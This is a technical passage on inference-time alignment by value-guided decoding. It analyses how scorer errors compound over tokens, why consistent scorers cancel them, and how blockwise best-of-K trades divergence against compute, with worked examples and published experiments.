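Long responses still need a very accurate scorer. To keep the distortion small in the letter task, $\varepsilon$ must be well below $1/\sqrt H$, which is 0.01 for a 10,000-token response. Estimating a success rate of 0.5 to within 1% takes about 10,000 completions of a single prefix.

### A scorer that is right one token late

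Guidance can also fail when the scorer has no random noise and no preference for one token. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes $H$ binary tokens by fair coin flips, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. They set $\beta = 1/H$, so each 1 multiplies a response's weight by $e$. The target picks 1 at every position with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 0.73. The true value is

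$$V^*(y_{1:h}) = \left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^{H-h}\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{h} y_k\Big).$$

The learned scorer assigns each prefix the true value of the prefix one token shorter: $\hat V(y_{1:h}) = V^*(y_{1:h-1})$. Its score is 0.68 times the true value for a prefix ending in 1 and 1.86 times the true value for a prefix ending in 0, so it is always within a factor of two.

When the sampler compares the two possible next tokens, their scores are identical because neither depends on the new token. The sampler therefore picks each with probability 0.5, and guidance has no effect. The average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.73 for the target. The KL divergence from the target is $\log\frac{1+e}{2} - \frac12$, or about 0.12 nats per token, which adds up to about 12 nats over 100 tokens.

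This scorer would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. On text from the base model, the logarithms of the learned and true values have a correlation of 0.995 at the hundredth token, because they share 99 of the 100 terms in the sum. But the choice of the next token depends only on the missing term. The score reflects each token's effect one position later, when token-wise guidance can no longer change that token, but a sampler that compares longer blocks can still use most of this information.

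### When the errors cancel

Errors do not compound if the scorer is **consistent**, meaning that each prefix's value is the average of the values of its one-token extensions under the base model's probabilities:

$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1}) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1}, z).$$

The true value function satisfies this, since it is the Bellman equation from the previous section. But an inaccurate scorer can satisfy it too.

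To see what consistency does to the product, write out the average $\bar\rho(y_{1:h-1})$. The target's probability for a token $z$ is the base model's probability times $V^*(x, y_{1:h-1}, z)/V^*(x, y_{1:h-1})$. Multiplying by $\rho$ replaces the $V^*$ in the numerator with $\hat V$, so

$$\bar\rho(y_{1:h-1}) = \frac{\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1}, z)}{V^*(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

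For a consistent scorer, the numerator is $\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})$, which makes $\bar\rho(y_{1:h-1})$ equal to $\rho(y_{1:h-1})$. The denominator at each position then cancels the numerator at the position before. The whole product telescopes, leaving

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \pi^*(y \mid x)\,\frac{\rho(y_{1:H})}{\rho_0},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the ratio for the bare prompt. Only the error on the finished response remains. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no response can be more than $1.05^2 = 1.1025$ times too likely, however long it is.

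Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a consistent scorer the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2\log(1+\varepsilon)}$, which is their general limit without the factor of $H$. For such a scorer, the tighter argument above gives a limit of $\frac12\log(1+\varepsilon)$, which also doesn't depend on length and is about 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Suppose the scorer in the letter task overrates only finished strings that end in a, again by 10%, and gives each shorter prefix the correct average of the resulting final scores. Every shorter prefix without a c then gets 1.05 times its true value, whichever letter it ends in. So the sampler chooses every letter with the correct probability except the last, which is a with probability 0.524. The total variation distance is 0.024 at any length, whereas the original scorer, with the same $\varepsilon$, reached 0.98 at 10,000 letters.

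The guided distribution can also be written without the true values:

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\hat V(x,y)}{\hat V(x)}\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})}{\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1}, z)}.$$

Each factor in this product is a prefix's score divided by the average score of its extensions, which equals 1 if the scorer is consistent. In the original letter task, the scores of the extensions of any prefix without a c average 1.05 times that prefix's true value. The scorer gives the prefix itself 1.1 times its true value if it ends in a, and exactly its true value if it ends in b. The factor is therefore 1.048 after an a and 0.952 after a b, and the product for a long response contains thousands of these factors.

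The compounding therefore comes from inconsistency, which a developer can measure from the outputs of the base model and the scorer, without labelled data. A consistent scorer isn't necessarily a good one. A scorer that gives every prefix the same value is perfectly consistent, but guiding with it just reproduces the base model. Inconsistency is also harmless if the factor is the same for all prefixes of a given length, because it then has no effect on the relative probabilities of responses.

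### Why regression does not produce consistency

Regression on completions compares each predicted value with a final outcome, but doesn't compare a prefix's value with the values of its extensions. Only perfect training would therefore ensure that these values are consistent with each other.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) tries to improve on single-outcome labels by requiring only that the values along a response match its reward in aggregate, which the paper describes as sequence-level consistency. This condition does not ensure that each prefix's value is the average over its possible next tokens, which is the property that makes the product telescope.

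The CD-Q loss of Mudgal and colleagues comes closer to consistency because it trains the scorer on the Bellman equation. But it reduces violations of the equation only on average over the training text, and guided text may differ from that text. Making a trained scorer exactly consistent would require recomputing each prefix's value from all its possible completions, which is intractable.

### Values taken from a second language model

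Another kind of scorer is consistent by construction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, distinguish explicit values, which a network predicts directly, from implicit values, which come from comparing a fine-tuned language model with the model it started from. If $\tilde\pi$ is the fine-tuned model, the implicit value changes with each token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

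$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) = \hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{\tilde\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Averaging $\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$ over next tokens under the base model cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves $\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})$ times the sum of the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the scorer is consistent even if the fine-tuning went badly.

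Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, prove the matching relation for the optimal model, in which the log of a prefix's true value equals the log of the ratio of the optimal model's probability for that prefix to the original model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They use this to fine-tune a model without a separate value network. Computing the constant is intractable, but it cancels when they compare several sampled responses to the same prompt.

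An implicit value has no advantage when it guides the base model it came from, because the base model's probabilities cancel at every step and the sampler draws from $\tilde\pi$, which a developer could have run directly. Implicit values are more useful when a small pair of models guides a larger one. Liu and colleagues use two models with 124 million parameters each to guide models with up to 1.5 billion.

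But consistency no longer holds exactly in that case. Suppose the small original model gives tokens A and B probability 0.5 each, and fine-tuning changes this to 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1 under the small original model. If the large model gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, the ratios average 1.48 under the large model. This average varies across prefixes, so the product does not telescope.

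This weakens an explanation by Rohatgi and colleagues for why Liu and colleagues found that implicit values work better for guiding single tokens and explicit values work better for scoring longer chunks. Consistency may well contribute to the difference, but the theorem does not cover a large model guided by a pair of small models.

A consistent scorer can still be hard to train accurately. The implicit value of a full response is a product of $H$ token-level ratios, so errors can build up within the value itself. If the fine-tuned model makes every token of a 1,000-token response 1% too likely, the full response is about 21,000 times too likely. The theorem assumes the final ratio stays within $1+\varepsilon$, which is a much stronger requirement for a product of 1,000 terms than for a single prediction. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that implicit values may be harder to learn.

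### Compounding errors in imitation learning

A related problem occurs in imitation learning, where a system learns to act from recordings of an expert, such as someone steering a car. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the system picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps.

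Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a single mistake can lead a system trained to imitate an expert into situations missing from the expert's demonstrations. The system has not learned what to do there, so it may keep making mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track.

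Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite a sequence-prediction example in which a system learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, but later has to predict from its own previous output. With a 1% error rate in training, their formula for the example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with the single mistake one would expect from that rate.

Under the ratio bound, by contrast, the scorer is as accurate on unfamiliar prefixes as on familiar ones, and guidance can go wrong without the sampler making any outright mistake. In the letter task, every letter the sampler writes is acceptable, and the harm comes from small shifts in probability that add up. The imitation result also describes how the number of mistakes grows, while the $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ law describes how the distance between two distributions grows.

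The remedies differ too. In imitation learning, the remedy is usually to collect more data. DAgger, introduced by Ross and colleagues, lets the system act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and trains on the enlarged dataset. The extra loss can then grow linearly with the number of steps if the expert can recover quickly from a wrong action. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, querying the expert doesn't help. Guidance may need no new data, because a scorer within the ratio bound is good enough for a sampler that can erase tokens and check finished text.

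Real scorers can have both problems. Guidance moves the sampler away from the text the scorer was trained on, just as a mistake moves an imitator away from the expert's recordings. The ratio bound may then fail on the prefixes that guidance makes common.

There is a closer parallel for implicit values, because ordinary language-model training is itself a form of imitation learning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study a model that learns to predict the next token of example text. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true distribution, its error need not grow with length. If it is not, there are cases where some setting of the model comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, but training selects one whose distance grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. (They use the Hellinger distance, another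 measure of the gap between two distributions.)

This is the same rate as in the letter task, but here the error arises in training. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid it in general. Other training methods could in principle, but the paper shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid it fully, even for a simple class of models. A small fine-tuned model that supplies implicit values could therefore be perfectly consistent, and its error could still grow with the length of the response.

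Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as in robotics. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable physical system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as less severe when the set of actions is finite, as it is with tokens. One remedy it studies for continuous actions is to choose several actions at a time.

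## What changes when the scorer chooses among blocks

Choosing several tokens at a time also helps during generation, because the scorer has fewer chances to introduce an error. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives this as one reason to prefer blocks, saying that an imperfect value model "may introduce cascading errors if queried at every token". The product identity gives the size of this effect.

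### Fewer factors in the product

Suppose the base model continues a prefix $y_{1:h}$ with a block $z$ of $M$ tokens. Multiplying the target's next-token formula over the $M$ positions cancels the values in between, which leaves

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, y_{1:h}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\frac{V^*(x, y_{1:h}, z)}{V^*(x, y_{1:h})}.$$

The sampler therefore needs only the value at the end of the block, and it can choose whole blocks by rejection sampling. Errors the scorer would make partway through the block have no effect, because the sampler doesn't run the scorer there.

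Replacing $V^*$ with the learned $\hat V$ gives the block form of the identity. If $H$ is a multiple of $M$,

$$\hat\pi_M(y \mid x) = \pi^*(y \mid x)\prod_{j=1}^{H/M}\frac{\rho(y_{1:jM})}{\bar\rho_M(y_{1:(j-1)M})}.$$

As before, $\rho$ is the ratio of learned to true value, and $\bar\rho_M$ is its average over $M$-token continuations drawn from the target distribution. Each factor can be as large as in token-wise guidance, but there are only $H/M$ of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $H = 200$ and $M = 20$, there are ten factors, so a response can be at most $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times too likely, compared with about 300 million times for token-wise guidance.

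The error in the distribution as a whole shrinks more slowly. Each use of the scorer adds at most $(\log(1+\varepsilon))^2/2$ nats to the KL divergence from the target, so the total variation distance is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{H}{M}}\,\log(1+\varepsilon).$$

In the same example, this limit falls from 35% to 8%.

These results do not require the scorer to be more accurate at the ends of blocks. Rohatgi and colleagues let each "action" in their theorems be a token or a chunk of tokens, so their guarantees also cover blocks, where $H$ is the number of actions instead of tokens.

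If the scorer is consistent, its errors cancel at any block length $M$, so the sampler draws from the same distribution whether $M$ is 1 or 20. Longer blocks then require more computation without improving the samples.

### The two examples in blocks of ten

In the letter task, the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%. When the sampler chooses among blocks of ten letters, this error affects only the last letter of each block, which is *a* with probability 0.524. The sampler draws the other nine letters from the target distribution. A 1,000-letter response therefore has 100 biased letters instead of 1,000. Its total variation distance from the target falls from 0.55 to 0.19, the same as for a 100-letter response under token-wise guidance.

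The improvement takes a lot of computation. Only $(2/3)^{10}$ of the base model's ten-letter blocks, or about 1 in 58, contain no *c*. The sampler also rejects some of these blocks when they end in *b*, to give those ending in *a* their higher weight. On average, it draws about 60 candidates for each block it accepts.

| Block length | Biased letters in 1,000 | Total variation distance | Candidates per accepted block |
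|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.26 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.19 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.13 | 3,500 |

The last column also gives the number of letters the base model writes for each letter the sampler keeps. Halving the distance requires blocks four times as long, which raises the number of candidates to roughly the fourth power. This is because the target makes each acceptable letter 1.5 times as likely as the base model does, so it makes an acceptable block $1.5^M$ times as likely, and the number of candidates rejection sampling needs grows with that ratio.

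The sampler could avoid some of this work by dropping a candidate at its first *c*. This does not bias the result, because a score of zero is always correct under the ratio bound. The base model would then write about three letters per candidate instead of ten, but the scorer would have to check every letter.

The late scorer, which gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one token shorter, benefits more from blocks. Guiding every token with this scorer had no effect. In a block of ten tokens, the score reflects the first nine, so the sampler chooses those with the correct probabilities and only the tenth at random. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.71, close to the target's 0.73. Over 100 tokens, the KL divergence from the target falls from 12 nats to 1.2. Rejection sampling needs about 31 candidates per accepted block.

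In the parity task, the result depends on where blocks end. With segments of five tokens, the idealised scorer is exact everywhere except one token before the end of each segment. If each block is one whole segment, the scorer can distinguish good blocks from bad ones. Half of the candidates are good, so every response passes, and eight segments take about 16 candidate blocks. If the first block has four tokens and the later ones have five, every decision falls where the scorer is uninformative, and by the next decision all the candidates contain the same mistake. Only 1 response in 256 then passes, no better than without guidance. This is a reason to end blocks at natural breaks, such as the end of a solution step, instead of after a fixed number of tokens.

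### Averaging out noise

A real scorer's errors are less regular than those in these examples. A simple model shows when longer blocks should help with noisy scores. Suppose each token adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the true quality of a response, with standard deviation $s$. The score of a prefix is its true quality plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error is "fresh", meaning that it is independent of the error on any other prefix.

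Candidate blocks of $M$ tokens then differ in true quality with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt M$, because independent variations add up in this way. However long the block is, its score carries only one error, of size $\sigma$. The correlation between score and true quality among the candidates is therefore

$$r = \frac{s\sqrt M}{\sqrt{M s^2 + \sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(M s^2)}}.$$

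Suppose the sampler reweights blocks by the exponential of a multiple of their scores. Raising the average score by $t$ standard deviations costs $t^2/2$ nats of divergence from the base model, and it raises true quality by $t \cdot r \cdot s\sqrt M$. If the sampler spends a total of $D$ nats evenly over $H/M$ blocks, then $t = \sqrt{2DM/H}$ and the gain over the whole response is

$$r \cdot s\sqrt{2DH}.$$

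Block length affects this gain only through $r$. Without noise, $r = 1$ at every block length, so guiding blocks and guiding single tokens give the same gain for the same divergence. When the noise is three times as large as one token's contribution ($\sigma = 3s$), $r$ is 0.32 for single tokens, 0.80 for blocks of 16 and 0.94 for blocks of 64. At a divergence of 5 nats, a perfect scorer would raise quality by 3.2 times the standard deviation of quality among unguided responses. The noisy scorer would raise it by 1.0 standard deviations when guiding single tokens and by 2.5 when guiding blocks of 16.

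The advantage disappears if the errors persist. Suppose a reward model scores confident wording too highly, and the excess stays in the score of every later prefix. Each token then adds a lasting error of size $\sigma$ as well as some true quality. Error and quality build up at the same rate over a block, so $r = 1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/s^2}$ whatever the block length. With $\sigma = 3s$, $r$ is 0.32. Longer blocks average out errors that vary from one prefix to the next, but not a consistent bias like this one.

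Among other simplifications, the model assumes that tokens contribute independently, whereas in real text a single word can decide whether a proof works. Noise in the model makes guidance less efficient but never harmful on average, so the model cannot by itself explain results worse than those without guidance.

### Blockwise best-of-$K$

Rejection sampling may need hundreds of candidates for a single block. Blockwise best-of-$K$, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, fixes the number at $K$. The sampler draws $K$ candidate blocks, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the block it keeps contains the end of the response.

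Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every value or taking its logarithm would not change the output. The developer sets the strength of guidance through $K$. This control is coarse because the weakest setting with any effect is $K = 2$, whereas token-wise guidance can use any strength $\lambda$.

The divergence from the base model has a simple upper limit. Imagine ranking all possible blocks from worst to best by score, and let $u$ be a block's position in the ranking, weighted by the base model's probabilities so that a random block is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $K$ random blocks has a position with density $K u^{K-1}$. If ties never occur, its divergence from a random block is

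$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1}\log\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\,du = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

This is the best-of-$K$ formula from earlier. The divergence over a response is the sum of the expected divergences of its blocks, so Beirami and colleagues multiply the formula by the expected number of blocks:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{H}{M} \right\rceil\right]\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right).$$

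The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ round up to a whole number of blocks, and the average accounts for responses of different lengths. The bound holds for any scorer, even a useless one, so it limits how far the text can move from the base model but does not show whether the text improves.

For $K = 4$ and a response of 128 tokens, the bound is as follows:

| Block length | Number of blocks | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
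|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 128 | 81 |

The base model generates 512 tokens in every row, but shorter blocks allow much stronger selection. With $K = 4$, four blocks give the same bound as choosing the best of about 34 complete responses, and sixteen blocks give the same bound as the best of about 72,000.

A larger $K$ also raises the bound. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for blocks of 16 tokens, the bound rises from 2.9 nats at $K = 2$ to 27.7 at $K = 16$. *CoDe* (2025) applies the same formula to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each block is then a group of steps.

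In the noise model with $\sigma = 3s$ and 128 tokens, short blocks give the larger gain for the same amount of generation, while long blocks give more for each nat of divergence. Best-of-4 on single tokens raises quality by 3.7 standard deviations with a divergence of 81 nats. Best-of-4 on blocks of 16 tokens raises it by 2.3 standard deviations with a divergence of 5.1 nats. Noise is therefore a reason to prefer blocks only if divergence is harmful, either because the model loses other abilities or because the scorer becomes less reliable on unusual text.

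### Why the bound is loose for short blocks

The bound assumes that all $K$ candidates are different, but short candidates are often identical. Suppose the base model gives one next token probability 0.95 and another 0.05. Four draws all produce the common token 81% of the time, and then the scorer has no effect. The true divergence is 0.12 nats if the scorer ranks the rare token higher and 0.05 if it ranks the common one higher, while the bound is 0.64 in both cases. Over 128 such tokens, the true total is at most about 15 nats, while the bound is 81.

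With the late scorer, all the candidates for a single token get the same score, so the sampler picks among them at random. The divergence is therefore zero, as it is when the candidates have identical text.

A theorem of Beirami and colleagues shows how quickly the first problem shrinks as blocks get longer. If different texts always get different scores, the gap between the bound and the true divergence of best-of-$K$ is at most $2K(K-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws are identical. For $K = 4$, the multiplier is 24. Two draws of the token above match with probability 0.905, so if every token were like this one, two 64-token blocks would match with probability 0.0017. The gap would then be at most 0.04 nats per block, compared with a bound of 0.64. For 32-token blocks, the theorem's limit on the gap exceeds the bound, so it is uninformative.

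Mudgal and colleagues use the bound as the divergence of blockwise methods, but they measure the divergence of token-wise guidance at each strength they test. Blockwise methods therefore appear to have moved further from the base model than they have. The overstatement is usually greatest for the shortest blocks, so it may explain some of the advantage they find for longer blocks at equal divergence.

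Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate for best-of-$K$, which uses the base model's probability for the chosen text. They conjecture, but do not prove, that its average is never below the true divergence. In the example above, it averages 0.16 nats when the scorer prefers the rare token and 0.05 when it prefers the common one. A developer could apply it to each block and add the results.

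### The cost of long blocks

Using blocks moves work from the scorer to the base model. Token-wise guidance of a 128-token response needs the scorer at all 128 positions, while the base model generates one response. With $K = 4$ candidates per block and $M = 32$ tokens in each block, the scorer scores only 16 prefixes, but the base model generates four times as much text.

Longer blocks need many more candidates to keep the guidance equally strong. The table below gives the $K$ that brings the bound to about 10 nats for a 128-token response, and the correlation $r$ from the noise model with $\sigma = 3s$. At equal divergence, $r$ is also the share of a perfect scorer's gain that the noisy scorer achieves.

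| Block length | Candidates per block | Share of a perfect scorer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 400 | 0.94 |
| 128 | 60,000 | 0.97 |

Lengthening blocks from 16 to 32 tokens quadruples the text the base model must write and improves the result by about a tenth. Going from 32 to 64 multiplies the text by more than twelve for a 6% improvement. Most of the benefit of averaging comes at shorter block lengths, while the amount of text keeps growing exponentially. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency advantage over best-of-$K$ would disappear. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) uses much shorter blocks, of two tokens for summaries and four for dialogue.

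Long blocks also delay the correction of mistakes. Suppose the base model makes a fatal mistake at each token with probability 0.02, and the scorer always recognises a block without one. The unguided model completes a 128-token response without a mistake 7.5% of the time. With four candidates per block, the sampler succeeds 95% of the time with blocks of 16 tokens, 52% with blocks of 64, and 27% with a single block of 128. Shorter blocks are always better with a scorer this good, because an early mistake in a long block makes the rest of the block useless, and often all four candidates contain a mistake.

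The sampler cannot undo a block after accepting it, so all later candidates start from the same prefix. This makes blocks correlated, which *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists as a drawback of this kind of search. If the accepted prefix contains a fatal mistake, increasing $K$ afterward does not help.

When $M = H$, blockwise best-of-$K$ becomes plain best-of-$K$. The sampler can then use the true final score if one is available, such as whether a program passes its tests, but it can no longer select a good beginning and continue from it.

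## Experiments that compare token and block guidance

An experiment that isolated the effect of block length would hold constant the scorer, the rule for choosing among candidates, and the amount of text the base model writes. It would also grade the results with something other than the scorer that guided them. Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once, so a better result for one block length can have more than one cause.

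### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues made an early comparison in a paper posted in 2023 and presented at ICML in 2024. Their base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model that is now several generations old. They also fine-tuned it into two value functions: CD-Q, which learns from the Bellman equation, and CD-FUDGE, which learns to predict the final reward directly.

Each value function guided the base model through both token-wise guidance and blockwise best-of-$K$. The methods differ in their selection rule and in how often they use the scorer, and the blockwise method generates $K$ times as much text. Using best-of-$K$ at every token would have been impractical because, even with two candidates, the bound on its divergence would reach 25 nats over a 128-token response, well above the 10-nat limit of these comparisons.

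The first experiment rewarded responses to Reddit conversations by the logarithm of their length. Length can be measured exactly, so neither a faulty reward model nor a biased judge could distort the result. At equal divergence, token-wise guidance produced longer responses than DPO and IPO, two methods that fine-tune the language model on preferences between responses.

Blockwise CD-Q did better still and matched best-of-$K$ with far fewer candidates. With $K = 6$, it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 while generating roughly an eighth as much text. The divergence bound is 2.9 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats per block for $K = 6$, so equal bounds imply about three blocks per response. This suggests that choosing the best of six three times had about the same effect as choosing the best of fifty once.

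Blockwise guidance also did better when Mudgal and colleagues held the amount of generated text fixed. They compared blockwise CD-Q with best-of-$K$ applied to a DPO-tuned model, using 4, 8 or 16 candidates for both. Blockwise CD-Q had the better trade-off between length and divergence at every $K$, and its advantage grew with $K$.

Length is an unusual reward, though, because a token-wise sampler can lengthen responses just by making the end-of-response token less likely. This may explain why CD-FUDGE worked well token by token but poorly with blocks. Its length predictions for finished responses were much noisier than CD-Q's, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this noise caused the poor result. Under the noise model in the previous section, noise should instead favor blocks, because longer blocks average out fresh errors. But a token-wise sampler mainly needs to know that stopping now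 gives a short response, while a sampler choosing among unfinished blocks has to predict which will run longest, which is harder with a noisy scorer.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The second experiment is closer to how people use guidance. Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, then trained the two value functions to predict its rewards. They used PaLM 2-L, a larger model, to judge whether the guided replies were better than the base model's.

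The value functions were much less accurate than the reward model at picking which of two complete replies people preferred. On test data, the reward model was right 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Mudgal and colleagues call this test necessary but not sufficient, since it covers only finished text.

With these weaker scorers, token-wise guidance improved little on the fine-tuning methods, while blockwise guidance improved on them substantially. Both methods used the same scorers, and a separate judge evaluated the text. Because Mudgal and colleagues plot blockwise guidance at an upper bound on its divergence, its advantage at equal divergence is at least as large as it appears. But the experiment does not separate the benefit of longer blocks from the benefits of keeping the top candidate and generating more text.

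Neither blockwise method matched best-of-$K$. This is weak evidence for waiting until the end to score the text, because best-of-$K$ ranked its candidates with the reward model itself and so had the more accurate scorer. Blockwise guidance did match best-of-$K$ in two follow-up tests. In one, CD-Q guided a different base model, PaLM 2-XS, without retraining. In the other, both methods started from a DPO-tuned model and used four candidates. On a third task, summarising Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-$K$.

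Mudgal and colleagues then varied the block length on the helpfulness and harmlessness task, up to 32 tokens. Shorter blocks generally won fewer comparisons at a given divergence. This agrees with the noise model, but the bound on divergence is loose for short blocks, which may explain part of the pattern. Measuring each blockwise sampler's divergence directly would show how much of the pattern comes from the loose bound.

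### Bracket strings

The most controlled comparison uses an artificial task. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, such as "[()]". Each string has 32 brackets, and four-fifths of the brackets in the training data are square. They then gave the model an opening of 16 round brackets, which is unlike its training data, and it completed the string correctly only 2.8% of the time.

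The scorer was a set of small networks, one for each length, trained on 10,000 of the base model's completions of this opening. Rohatgi and colleagues tested blocks of 1 to 16 tokens, with 2 to 32 candidates per block, under two selection rules. One rule kept the block with the highest value, and the other drew a block with probability proportional to its value. They generated 3,000 completions for each setting, which a program can check exactly.

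The table gives the percentage of correct completions for 8 and 32 candidates, with the number of different correct strings in brackets.

| Block length | Keep the top of 8 | Keep the top of 32 | Draw from 8 | Draw from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 (18) | 92.6 (1) | 52.7 (131) | 54.6 (129) |
| 2 | 88.0 (41) | 93.6 (2) | 49.8 (126) | 59.6 (130) |
| 4 | 72.6 (104) | 92.4 (25) | 45.1 (124) | 64.5 (140) |
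| 8 | 49.2 (114) | 89.9 (70) | 37.7 (112) | 69.3 (132) |
| 16 | 20.6 (106) | 58.4 (130) | 19.7 (112) | 58.0 (137) |

Within a column, the scorer, the selection rule and the number of tokens the base model writes stay the same, so only the block length can explain differences larger than chance. With 3,000 completions per setting, chance accounts for about a percentage point.

The low accuracy of 16-token blocks comes almost entirely from a shortage of correct candidates rather than from scorer errors. Each block contains all the remaining brackets, so the sampler can succeed only if at least one candidate is a correct completion. Each candidate has a 2.8% chance of being correct, so the chance of having at least one is 20% with 8 candidates and 60% with 32. The accuracy of both selection rules is within two percentage points of these limits, so the scorer almost always identifies a correct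 candidate when there is one.

With single tokens, the scorer limits accuracy more than the number of candidates does. When the sampler draws single tokens by value, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 barely changes the accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues also ran exact token-wise guidance, which reweights all eight symbols in the vocabulary without sampling candidates, and it was right 58.0% of the time. It still fails because the scorer gives some value to prefixes that can no longer lead to a balanced string. If the risk is spread evenly over 17 tokens, a 58% success rate corresponds to a 3% chance of a fatal choice at each token.

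With 32 candidates, 8-token blocks do best under the drawing rule because the sampler makes three decisions instead of 17 and usually has some good candidates to choose from. With 8 candidates, accuracy falls steadily as blocks get longer because the shortage of good blocks outweighs the benefit of fewer decisions. Longer blocks therefore help a reweighting sampler only if it can generate many more candidates.

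A related measurement suggests why the scorer does better at the end of a longer block. Rohatgi and colleagues took an opening that token-wise guidance completed correctly about half the time, and recorded where each failed string first became impossible to complete correctly. The most common positions were 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 17. The scorer's average value dropped rapidly over the following tokens. Its value therefore tends to drop soon after a mistake, which is too late for token-wise guidance but often in time to reject an 8-token block that contains both the mistake and the tokens after it.

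When the top-scoring candidate is kept, single tokens with 8 candidates give the highest accuracy in the table, 97.5%, because the scorer's top choice is usually safe even when its scores are poor probability estimates. But this selection method reduces variety. With 32 candidates, single-token selection produced about 2,800 correct completions, all identical. Its accuracy was also lower than with 8 candidates, probably because a larger sample more often contains rare tokens that the scorer overrates.

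Token-wise guidance is also more efficient. The exact version reached 58.0% accuracy and produced 132 different strings while writing 17 tokens per response. Under the drawing rule, the blockwise sampler needed 32 candidates and 544 tokens to clearly improve on this. However, exact reweighting takes little compute with a vocabulary of eight symbols, and the table covers only one opening and one set of trained networks. On other tasks, the best block length will depend on how often the base model succeeds and where the scorer makes mistakes.

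### Blocks against whole responses

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison with ordinary text. The base model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, wrote replies of up to 256 tokens to 1,024 prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. One reward model rated helpfulness and another rated harmlessness. A value function built on GPT-2 Large learned to predict both rewards.

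The paper's method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), keeps the block with the highest weighted sum of the two predicted rewards. It recalculates the weights at every block to favour whichever objective is doing worse. The table shows its results on the weaker objective with 16-token and 256-token blocks. Using the longer blocks amounts to best-of-$K$.

| Block length | Candidates | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Reward on the weaker objective |
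|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 256 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.80 |

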